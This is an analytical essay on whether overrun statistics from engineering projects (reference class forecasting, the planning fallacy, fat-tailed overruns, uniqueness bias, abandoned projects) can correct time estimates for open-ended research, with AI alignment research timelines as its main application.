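# Whether overrun statistics from engineering projects apply to open-ended research

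## What overrun statistics measure and how forecasts are corrected with them

Large construction and software projects usually take longer and cost more than their planners forecast. Researchers have recorded these overruns for railways, roads, dams, buildings and IT systems, and some governments now use the records to correct new estimates. Before approving a railway, for example, officials add a percentage based on the overruns of earlier railways. This method suits work that resembles earlier work and has an identifiable end date. It is much less clear that it suits open-ended research, where nobody knows the answer, method or end point at the start and the work may never succeed.

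This matters in practice for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers are building ever more capable systems at the same time, and a method for keeping such a system to its developers' intentions is most useful if it exists before the system does. So anyone deciding how many researchers to fund, which agenda (a sustained line of research with a stated aim and approach) to start first, or how long to hold a system back needs some idea of how long the research will take. If a group estimates three years, and research estimates slip the way tunnel estimates do, a planner should expect the work to take longer than that. How much longer depends on what the overrun statistics measure.

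### The overrun ratio

The basic quantity is the overrun ratio, which is the actual duration or cost divided by the estimate. A job expected to take ten months that took fifteen has a ratio of 1.5, or a 50% overrun. Most tables give the percentage, which is easy to confuse with the ratio.

To compute the ratio at all, one needs a baseline estimate, a fixed deliverable and an observed finish.

The size of an overrun depends on which forecast it is measured against, because planners revise their estimates as they go. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, collected the forecasts that officials had logged at three approval stages for 25 large road schemes. The average time overrun was 58% against the earliest forecast, 30% against the next, and 18% against the forecast made when the works were ready for tender, even though these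 were largely the same roads with the same opening dates. The right baseline depends on the question. Bent Flyvbjerg, the scholar behind much of this literature, uses the budget when the decision to build is made, because he wants to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed. His critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contracting, which comes later and gives smaller overruns on average. In their reply to those critics, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) accept that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor.

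The Sydney Opera House shows how an overrun ratio can mislead when the deliverable changes. In 1957 its planners expected it to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. The ratio of the two costs is about 14.6, but it compares the estimate for one building with the cost of a smaller one. The overrun ratio for the planned building can't be calculated, because that building was never built.

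Dams have a fairly clear finish. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) measures a project's duration from its approval by the main financiers and decision makers to the date of full commercial operation. A project that never reaches such a date has no overrun ratio, so the statistics exclude it.

### The planning fallacy

Ratios tend to exceed 1, perhaps partly because of how people forecast their own work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late.

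*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students finishing their honors theses at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer asked each student for the most accurate prediction they could give of their submission date, and the course coordinator recorded the actual date. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a ratio of about 1.6. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they predicted. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date. The averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

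In this experiment, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who forecast a longer wait generally did take longer. Their estimates were too low but still informative, which is why multiplying them by a constant helps. If the estimates had been unrelated to the actual times, multiplying them all by 1.6 would have corrected the average but given no student a useful date.

In a further study, the same researchers had people think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 74% of their remarks were about the future, nearly all of them plans for doing the work, and 7% were about their own past experience. When the researchers told people to connect relevant past experiences to the new prediction, the optimism went away.

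This is the difference between the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand (the steps, the people, the likely snags), and the outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example of a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the project would still take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He said that about 40% had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. He also judged his own team slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but hadn't used it until he was asked. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the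 schools rarely used the curriculum.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The reference class is the set of past cases to which a planner compares the new one. Flyvbjerg gives the steps as follows:

1. Choose a reference class of past, similar projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.
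2. Work out the distribution of overruns in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution, and read off the correction.

Planners correct an estimate by adding an uplift, a percentage that lowers the chance of overrun to a chosen level. If X is the overrun of a project in the class and r is the risk of overrun the client accepts, the uplift is the smallest x for which Pr(X ≤ x) is at least 1 − r. Among past projects, this is the smallest overrun that no more than a share r of them exceeded.

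For rail projects, Flyvbjerg's distribution gives an uplift of 40% if the client accepts a 50% chance of overrun, 57% for a 20% chance, and 68% for a 10% chance. For a metro line with a base estimate of £300 million, the budgets would be £420 million, £471 million and £504 million. (Flyvbjerg's own worked example mistakenly gives £504 million for the 20% chance.) A funder with many projects can accept the 50% level, since savings on some pay for overspending on others. For a single project with no further funding available, he recommends the 80th or 90th percentile, which means a 20% or 10% chance of overrun.

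The same arithmetic applies to schedules. For the Hong Kong roads, Flyvbjerg and colleagues computed uplifts at the earliest approval stage of 26% for a 50% risk of delay and 75% for a 20% risk. A five-year schedule then becomes 6.3 or 8.75 years.

The planner assumes that the new project is neither better nor worse than the class, without trying to predict which particular things will go wrong. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did. Step 1 therefore requires almost all the judgment, and there uniqueness bias, planners' tendency to see their project as more singular than it is, can lead them to reject every available class.

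The uplifts also depend on which projects are in the reference class. The UK Department for Transport adopted its uplifts in 2004, basing those for rail on 46 projects. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a consultancy's report for the same department, repeated the exercise with 355 rail projects, only 18 of them British. Even for rail, a well-established category, the median cost overrun fell from 40% to 19% with the larger sample, while the 80th percentile barely changed (57% to 60%). Tests of the method on building and transport projects have mostly favored it over conventional estimating, but it would be a mistake to treat any one uplift as fixed.

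### Typical figures, for time and for cost

People often quote an overrun for a type of project without saying whether it is in cost or time. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, lists the usual mean overruns. For time, they are 23% for transport projects and 45% for dams. For cost, they are 73% for IT projects, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games.

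Anyone drawing up a research timeline needs the time figures, and they are mostly much smaller than the cost figures that make headlines. The Olympics are the extreme case. The opening ceremony can hardly move, so whatever goes wrong has to come out as extra cost. (Not quite everything: the retractable roof that Montreal promised for its 1976 Games was in place in 1989.)

Oxford Global Projects report both kinds for the same project types, counting from the decision to build. Their means leave out the lowest and highest 5% of cases.

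| Project type | Time: mean | Time: median | Time: 80th percentile | Cost: mean | Cost: median | Cost: 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 28% | 20% | 61% | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 20% | 11% | 57% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 17% | 4% | 40% | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 32% | 5% | 68% | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 28% | 0% | 58% | 42% | 0% | 50% |

A project that exceeds its budget usually runs late too, but the size of one overrun doesn't reliably predict the size of the other. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical project among 1,355 public-sector IT projects had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. The gap is wider among the British IT projects in the 2020 data, where the mean cost overrun is 9% and the mean time overrun is 78%, though the time figure comes from only 36 projects.

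### Why the tail is fat

In every row of the table, the mean is larger than the median even after trimming, a sign that most projects miss by a little and a few miss by an enormous amount. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) examined the tail of the cost distribution in 4,677 IT projects with both estimated and actual costs. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. (The review cites this study for its 73% figure, but the study's mean overrun is 80%.) The *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) added that 1,870 projects, about four in ten, cost more than their estimate, and 495, about one in ten, cost more than twice their estimate. The worst case was a small job to customize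 workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Though the sum is small, that one job adds 0.06 to the mean ratio of the whole sample.

For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the researchers fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.3. Under the fitted curve, about 41% of these projects cost more than four times their estimate, about 41% of those cost more than eight times, and so on at the same rate for each doubling. Under a bell curve, each doubling would leave a much smaller share than the one before. With an exponent between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation computed from such data describes little beyond the sample itself.

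The schedule data cover fewer projects (962) and have a thinner tail, with an exponent of 3.3. In that tail, about a fifth of the projects that exceed a given overrun also exceed twice that overrun, compared with about two fifths for cost. Long delays are still much more common than under a bell curve, but a project is less likely to take fifty times its planned duration than to cost fifty times its budget.

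Flyvbjerg and his coauthors suggest that the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. To see whether this could be enough to produce the tail, they simulated projects with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no dependents, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. The program picked a component at random, gave it an overrun of random size, and passed the same overrun on to every component that depended on it, then to their dependents, and so on. An overrun that began in an isolated component went no further, but one that began in the component with 75 dependents ruined the whole project's budget. Over 5,000 runs, a power law fitted the tail of the totals, though only just (p = 0.07 on the test for a mismatch).

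The simulation is only suggestive. The researchers put in the two heavily connected components by hand, following earlier findings on real systems, and let the initial overrun go as high as 280 units because 280 was the largest ratio in their data. The simulation shows that problems spreading between components can produce a fat tail, but it can't show that they produced this one.

A manager who adds 58% to an IT schedule has allowed enough time for four projects in five. The uplift can't be used to estimate how late the fifth will be, and because overruns have a long tail, that delay may be several times the planned duration.

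### The dispute over causes

Researchers agree that overruns are common but disagree about why. Flyvbjerg blames two kinds of bias, optimism (the planning fallacy on a large scale) and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters competing for funds deliberately understate costs because they would lose with honest figures. He points to interviews in which planners admitted doing this. He also argues that honest errors would fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improved, whereas in his data 86% of transport projects overran and accuracy did not improve in 70 years.

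Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika, Jeffrey Pinto and others put more weight on ordinary error caused by complexity, pervasive uncertainty, changes in what the client wants, and the limits of forecasting. In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues, who include Pinto, summarize the argument that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic and that estimating in groups may reduce individual bias. Ika, Love and Pinto have since argued that bias and error work together. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that changed scope and complexity are real causes but not root causes, because planners know about them and keep underestimating them.

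Flyvbjerg's statistical argument is strong for transport but a good deal weaker for IT. In his own data, IT projects overrun and underrun about equally often, which is what he says honest error would look like, but the worst overruns are very large. He and his coauthors propose that interdependence among components causes these extreme cases, which seems much like the complexity his critics have in mind.

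A transport ministry can apply an uplift to its forecasts without knowing why past projects overran, because next year's railway will face the same optimism, politics and geology as the last one, and the uplift covers them all together. Anyone applying the uplift in a different field needs to know the cause. If overruns mostly reflect promoters lowering their estimates to win approval, the uplift should apply to forecasters who are bidding for something. If they mostly reflect people planning from the inside view, it should apply almost anywhere, including to a thesis or laboratory research.

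## The arguments for and against applying them to research

The argument for correcting research timelines with the engineering record has three premises:

1. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, across many kinds of task.
2. The cause is the inside view, not anything about concrete or code.
3. Researchers planning research take the inside view too.

Therefore researchers' estimates are too short, and the record of past overruns can correct them.

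The argument against starts from what that record consists of:

1. An overrun ratio needs a fixed deliverable and an observed finish.
2. The published ratios come from projects that had both.
3. Open-ended research lacks them.
4. A number carries over to a new case only where the process that produced it is also at work.

Therefore the published ratios can't show how far open-ended research will outlast its estimates.

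Someone could accept nearly everything in both lists. It can be true both that the estimates are too short and that nobody knows by how much. The two sides disagree only about whether past overruns can show how much to correct the estimates.

The claim about many kinds of task has good support, some of it academic. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, retells two experiments. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing similar tasks. Christmas shoppers who described detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who made no such plans expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. Both tasks had a fixed deadline, though, which seems to have affected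 when people finished more than their plans did. Most research questions have no such deadline.

There is good evidence that the inside view causes overruns on small tasks, since the optimism in Buehler's experiments went away when people connected their past experience to the new prediction. The evidence is weaker for projects. If the inside view were enough to cause an overrun, the typical IT project would exceed its budget, and it doesn't. Schedules fit the claim better, since the typical public-sector project in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data ran late.

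There is little direct evidence about researchers, but it includes the 37 thesis writers and Kahneman's curriculum team. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, yet *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) reports that his team heard the expert's figures, debated them for a few minutes and carried on because the forecast "seemed unreal".

On the other side, much of the work in open-ended research has deliverables, even though the question does not. Running a specified experiment, collecting a data set and writing up a result all have a recognizable end. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, advises managers who can't find an analogue for their project to break it into components that may have one. A research group can do this too, but it usually doesn't know how many components there will be. Suppose a plan allows for three experiments of four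 months each. If each takes 30% longer than planned, the year becomes about 16 months. If the group then needs nine experiments to get an answer, the work takes about 47 months, or 3.9 times the plan. Slow experiments account for a factor of 1.3 and extra experiments for a factor of 3. Engineering records are of some use in predicting how long each experiment will take, but almost none in predicting how many will be needed.

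### Direction, size and shape

Part of the disagreement goes away once people specify what they expect to transfer to research. It could be the direction of the error (estimates are too short), its size (the multiplier) or its distribution (how the misses are spread out, and how fat the tail is).

The direction of the error, that estimates run too low, has the best claim to apply to research. A forecaster can establish it without an overrun ratio, because if the predicted date has passed and the question is still open, the estimate was too low, whatever happens later. The premise about observed finishes therefore doesn't weaken this claim. The premise about deliverables weakens it only if researchers quietly swap the question for an easier one, which is a problem for completion criteria. All three premises of the argument for transfer are about direction. Underestimation still isn't guaranteed,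 because an idea from elsewhere sometimes suddenly resolves a research question, which hardly ever happens in tunnel construction. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, whom Hanson quotes in *Beware the Inside View* (2007), call the outside view a conservative approach that misses extreme and exceptional events but does well with common ones.

The inside view doesn't predict how large overruns will be. If a bias shared by all planners determined their size, overruns would be similar everywhere, but Cantarelli and colleagues cite mean cost overruns from 1% to 238% across 25 types of project. The mean also varies within one type. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean cost overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects, while the later sample of 4,677 had a mean of 80%. Because the distribution Flyvbjerg and colleagues found has such a fat tail, the mean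 depends heavily on how many extreme cases a sample happens to include.

Overrun figures from one kind of project can serve as a minimum estimate for another without any claim that the two are alike. *Uniqueness Bias* describes a Swedish official who needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear reactors and storing the waste, which almost nobody had done in a planned way. Consultants had given him a cost risk lower than the one Flyvbjerg had published for ordinary roads and railways. He thought this made no sense, since people have built roads for centuries, and proposed using the transport figures as a minimum. Flyvbjerg, who had first told him that no data existed, helped develop the method, and it became national policy.

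A research planner could reason the same way. Road planners must add 57% to their schedule estimate for an 80% chance of opening on time, and research is less familiar than road building, so an estimate of three years should become at least 4.7. This is probably a sound minimum, provided the researchers haven't already padded their estimate. But it doesn't show how much longer the research could take, and someone deciding how long to hold back an AI system would want to know whether to expect closer to six years or thirty.

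The shape of the overrun distribution depends even less on the inside view. If every planner underestimates by the same factor, every overrum ratio grows by that factor, and a power-law tail keeps its exponent. So a fat tail has to come from differences in how work goes wrong, and whether it carries over to research depends on the premise about a shared process. In the 2011 sample of IT projects, one in six overran its budget by 200% on average, which implies that the other five came in slightly under budget on average. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other project types and found it riskier than any of them, mostly because of its tail. It attributes this partly to IT projects being bespoke and suggests modularity as a remedy.

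Research is among the most bespoke kinds of work, since people rarely repeat an experiment unless they doubt the result. If bespokeness helps cause fat tails, the tail of overruns for research should be at least as fat as the one for IT. But this inference relies on a proposed explanation and leaves out abandoned projects.

Flyvbjerg and his critics also disagree about whether the distribution of past outcomes accounts for problems nobody could have foreseen. In *Uniqueness Bias*, he and his coauthors argue that it includes even the unknown unknowns, because whatever went wrong in past projects is already reflected in their results. According to Cantarelli and colleagues' summary, Love, Pinto and others reply that this confuses risk, which can be given a probability, with uncertainty, which can't. Flyvbjerg seems right about the next railway, because the surprises on earlier railways are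 a fair sample of the ones it will meet. His argument applies to a research question only if there is a class of past questions whose surprises resemble the ones ahead, and people have been arguing for two decades about whether such a class exists.

### Which past cases count as similar

The argument goes back at least to a mailing-list thread of October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one source. He argued that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to provide an outside view of its date.

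Hanson answered that claims of novelty could form a reference class of their own. People have often predicted events that they said were unlike anything before. One could collect those predictions, count how many came true, and measure how long those took.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had picked this class when he already had a good idea of what it would show, and asked why he hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source listed the instances, so whoever collected them would tend to remember the ones that suited their thesis. The curriculum team, by contrast, had an obvious class and an expert who already knew the answer. Hanson (2005) replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition, that one can do statistics on any data set, and that the inside view is so often bad that a crude outside view is usually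 a big improvement.

Yudkowsky's condition is too strict as a general rule. The railways in Flyvbjerg's classes come from different countries and decades and are far from identically distributed, yet planners still do better with the classes than without them. His worry about choosing the class after the answer is harder to dismiss. Still, people can collect something like Hanson's class. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, searched the literature for predictions about AI, and *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analyzes the 95 that amount to a timeline. The experts' predictions disagreed widely with one another and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Predictors tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. These findings are a reason to distrust a predicted date for AI, but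 they give no overrun multiplier, because none of the predictions could be compared with an actual completion date.

Yudkowsky developed his side in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented skeptic, Phaecrinon. Plato argues that death must lead back to life as sleep leads back to waking, and dismisses every objection as a refusal to take the outside view. Phaecrinon answers that the outside view works across cases with a similar causal structure. The inside view is better when engineers understand every part of a new bridge precisely, as their accurate predictions show. The outside view is better when many people have attempted the same messy task and were usually too optimistic. Both may fail when the process is poorly understood and unlike others, and the sign of this is that people can't agree on which cases are similar.

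By these criteria, writing a thesis is one of the messy tasks that many people have attempted. Alignment research is harder to classify. It is also prone to optimism and unforeseen delays, but different forecasters may compare it to proving a conjecture, making aircraft safe or developing a drug, and these comparisons lead to very different timelines.

In the dialogue, Plato also makes good arguments. He points out that if people may argue about reference classes, every software manager will put his project in the class of projects that finished on time. He adds that an outside view can be a poor estimate and still be the best one available. This is a strong reply to anyone who would ignore the past and trust a plan. It helps much less when two outside views differ by a factor of ten, because a planner who accepts both learns only that the answer lies in a very wide range.

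In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky uses "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks a different comparison. Hanson had compared the arrival of AI with the beginnings of farming and industry, another writer had compared it with failed prophecies of a new world, and Yudkowsky could just as well compare it with the origin of life. His test is whether the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. Hanson answered in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should compare how well grounded each side's abstractions are, including their track records. This approach is more useful than Yudkowsky's test for research, where new projects never quite match past ones, because forecasters must show a track record as well as a similarity to past cases.

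*In defense of the outside view*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky was writing, argues that the planning data apply to research. The data include students' academic projects, building a general AI is a research project, and large projects run late too. The post also suggests checking what AI researchers had said about their own past schedules. One commenter replied that this counts against dates and particular projects, but not against the possibility of AI itself. That seems right, because a record of missed dates is evidence about the next date but much weaker evidence about feasibility.

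In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the outside view is ordinary induction, much like running a regression on past projects. It exposes either a gap in the forecaster's model or a bias in the forecaster. People fill the gaps as they gather data, and once they have a good explanatory model they no longer need an outside view. The biases remain, so arguments from human bias can hold across very different fields and eras, provided people are biased in that particular way.

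This is the best argument for applying only the direction of error to research. A commenter who thought the great economic transitions might share a cause asked Armstrong what "strong reasons" he had for treating them as separate, and didn't get an answer he accepted. Claims about bias need similar justification. Research forecasts have to show a tendency to underestimate before anyone can be confident that it applies to them, and the typical IT budget suggests that it may not.

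In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of strange ideas and plain intuition. By his rough impression, only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet all of them benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He wants people to name the method instead. In one of his examples, which could come from almost any discussion of research timelines, a speaker lengthens his estimate because he thinks things usually take longer than expected. "Eh, 2x longer seems good enough for now," he says, adding that he ought to look for data. Evidence supports lengthening the estimate, but the factor of two is the speaker's guess. Kokotajlo doesn't rule out the adjustment, but he wants people to call it bias correction.

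A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", that the distinction often helps, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Either piece of advice would work for research planning, as long as anyone who doubles an estimate has to give a source for the factor of two.

A forecast can use a reference class of research without an overrun ratio. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which start from Laplace's rule of succession. Under that rule, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). If the chance of success on the first attempt is p, the chance after n failures is 1/(n + 1/p). If p is 1% and each year counts as one attempt, the chance for the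 next year falls to 1 in 150 after fifty failed years. The formula needs neither finished cases nor a planner's estimate. But someone must choose p and decide what counts as an independent attempt, so the argument about similarity returns in the choice of inputs. The review reports that the method usually gives longer timelines than inside-view models, though the gap nearly closes under some settings.

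### Uniqueness bias

Software managers like Plato's do exist, and the best evidence against their view comes from *Uniqueness Bias*, by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The researchers contacted 365 organizations, 34 of which shared records of estimated and actual performance, and then interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects. Each leader rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

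Across 167 projects, each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun (95% confidence interval 1 to 9). On the fitted line, projects their leaders rated 1 cost about 6% less than estimated, and those rated 10 cost about 38% more. The chance of an extreme overrun, defined as 76% or more, rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top.

The researchers then compared the scope and dates of the 59 projects that scored 7 or higher with those of other projects, and found precedents for all 59. Five were regulatory compliance projects at banks that had done similar ones before. In another case, a manager in the Czech Republic called his project absolutely unique, but it installed a standard software package that his company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places.

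For schedules, though, they found no significant link (Kendall's tau 0.05, p = 0.524, from 108 projects). They attribute this to the small sample, which may be right, but a correlation of 0.05 is close to zero. *The Uniqueness Trap* nevertheless tells managers that the perception of uniqueness leads them to "blow through budgets and schedules". The study's significant result is about cost, so it gives little support to an argument against a research timeline.

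The causal claim is also less secure than the correlation. The interviews took place after the projects had ended, so a leader whose project went badly may have then decided that it was one of a kind, and the researchers concede that their analysis can't rule this out. Leaders gave higher scores to projects with many design unknowns and shifting requirements, which suggests that some were noticing real difficulty.

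The study is a good reason to disregard a research team's claim that its project is different until somebody independent has looked for precedents. It can't show how projects without precedents turn out, because it found none. It concludes that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but if every project it checked had a precedent, actual uniqueness didn't vary, so no correlation could be measured. The sample also contains only completed IT projects, so none of them is open-ended.

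Flyvbjerg and his coauthors doubt that truly unique projects exist. Their hardest case is the Apollo program, but they quote NASA's leaders at the time, who insisted that the basic knowledge and technology for a moon landing already existed. The people running Apollo could point to hundreds of earlier spaceflights and say they only had to put the pieces together. To make the same case for a three-year estimate, an alignment researcher would have to argue that the basic knowledge for controlling systems more capable than people already exists, and whether it does is a large part of what the research is meant to find out.

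### Where the method has been tested

The argument about similarity can be partly tested by seeing how reference class forecasting performs as the class gets looser. The most direct evidence among the 61 papers reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues is a 2016 study by Batselier and Vanhoucke. They built four reference classes for one construction project, ranging from construction projects in general to the finishing of offices. The method beat the two standard techniques, earned value management and Monte Carlo simulation, only when the class was similar enough to the project. One project is very little evidence, though their follow-up with 23 projects also favored the method.

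In a 2021 study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that forecasts became more accurate as they matched projects on more properties, but each added property left fewer projects in the reference class and made the result less reliable. This trade-off would be severe for a researcher choosing a class for an alignment agenda, because there may be only one or two very similar past agendas, or none.

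The method has had some unfavorable results even in engineering. Iceland's road administration had little need of it, probably because its forecasts were already accurate. An uplift therefore depends on the forecasters' habits as well as the kind of work, which is another reason not to apply it to a different profession. A long study of a Danish public megaproject found that the method didn't improve the estimates. Among 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects and also some good ones. A 2023 study used cost data from nine American plants to test the method on nuclear decommissioning, the task for which the Swedish official had only a lower bound. Conventional methods sometimes did better at moderate confidence levels, while reference classes did better at high ones.

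In 2017 Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma reviewed the literature and found no experimental, statistically validated studies of the method's effectiveness outside engineering. The later tests that Cantarelli and colleagues summarize cover projects such as chemical plants, dams, oil and gas projects and reactors, but none covers research.

Fusion power comes closest to connecting engineering projects with open-ended research. According to the *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), planners have no past fusion plants to learn from, so programs such as Britain's STEP assemble a mixed reference class from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. This shows that planners will use a loose class when they have no better one, but there is no evidence yet that it works, because nobody has finished a fusion power plant to compare with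 the forecast. A power plant is also a fixed deliverable, which open-ended research lacks.

A recent test does come from research, although it concerns results, not durations. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a published paper, designed early-stage follow-up experiments, and registered in advance the probability that each would produce a stated event. The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while a base rate taken from the experiments on the other papers scored 0.240, so in this test forecasts based on the details of the case were more accurate than a loose reference class.

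However, the agents' reading and searching added little. A copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registrations forecast about as well as the agent, and the average of six models did better (0.179). GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The argument for transfer depends on research planners sharing the human habit of optimism. If AI agents do the planning, someone would have to check this for each model.

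## Abandoned projects and the records that leave them out

Kahneman's curriculum team expected to finish its textbook in about two years and took eight. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this a 300% schedule overrun. But a total overrun can be calculated only for a team that finishes, and many comparable teams never finished.

In a book excerpt also titled *Beware the Inside View*, Kahneman writes that until the curriculum expert mentioned those teams, nobody in the room had considered that their own team might fail. He thinks they should all have quit that day, because none of them was willing to put six more years into a project with a 40% chance of failure.

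The expert's figure of seven to ten years describes only the 60% of teams that finished. A team still at work would rather know when it will have an even chance of having finished its book. Since six in ten teams finish, half of all teams are done by the 83rd percentile of the finishers' times (0.5 divided by 0.6). If those times are spread evenly between seven and ten years, the 83rd percentile is 9.5 years, while the median finisher takes 8.5. Against a forecast of two years, including the teams that gave up raises the overrun ratio from 4.25 to 4.75.

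That is a modest change, but a planner who wants an 80% chance of a finished book cannot get it by choosing a later date if only 60% of teams ever finish one.

Suppose a share *a* of starters gives up, and a planner wants the date by which a share *q* of starters will have finished. That date is the *q*/(1 − *a*) quantile of the finishers' times. If *q* is larger than 1 − *a*, there is no such date.

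| Share of starters who give up | Finishers' percentile for a 50% chance | Finishers' percentile for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 80th |
| 10% | 56th | 89th |
| 20% | 63rd | 100th (the slowest finisher) |
| 40% | 83rd | none |
| 50% | 100th (the slowest finisher) | none |
| 60% | none | none |

Therefore, no uplift can reduce the risk of overrun to 20% once more than a fifth of starters give up, and there is no median overrun once more than half do. Past that point, no multiplier can turn an estimate into the time a typical starter needs. The finishers still have a median overrun, but a new team doesn't know whether it will finish.

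### What the databases contain

The overrun databases contain only completed projects, including the 219 in the uniqueness study and the 5,392 IT projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected to study the fat tail. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn of a different selection bias: organizations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than average, so overruns elsewhere are probably worse.

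In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) concede that their results may be biased because their 2,062 public investments include only ones that somebody undertook. Governments tend to approve proposals that look cheap, and some look cheap only because the estimate happens to be too low. Approved projects would then overrun on average even if every estimator were honest and unbiased. Flyvbjerg and Bester add that statistics can do little about this, because a proposal that nobody carried out has no actual cost to record. A project abandoned half-built likewise has no final cost to record.

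Choosing projects for their low estimates makes overruns look larger than forecasters' errors are, while leaving out abandoned projects makes a new project's prospects look better than they are. Both biases could affect research. A funder who picks the agendas with the shortest timelines will tend to pick those with the most underestimated timelines, and will then see results only from the ones that finish.

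Researchers studying abandoned megaprojects have had to look outside the overrun databases. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023), in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, used newspapers, government websites and official statements to reconstruct the histories of 30 infrastructure projects, most costing more than $1 billion, that their owners or governments ended during construction. They sorted the causes into six groups: socio-political opposition, environmental harm, financial distress, regulation, force majeure (such as an armed attack or an epidemic) and technology. Projects rarely ended for a single reason. Socio-political opposition was the most common, in 17 of the 30 cases, while technology was a listed cause in only two, the Keystone XL oil pipeline and the Bellefonte nuclear plant.

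Fourteen of the 30 are American nuclear projects, and one of them shows how causes of abandonment can overlap. Work on the new reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina began in 2013. Late structural modules raised costs by more than $1.2 billion, a bankruptcy followed, and the project ended in July 2017 because of financial distress that construction problems had caused. In Italy, by contrast, voters ended the Montalto di Castro plant in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, regardless of how construction was going.

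Juarez Cornelio and colleagues describe early terminations as limited in number but don't estimate how often they happen. Their sample can't be used to estimate this, because it includes only projects that ended early.

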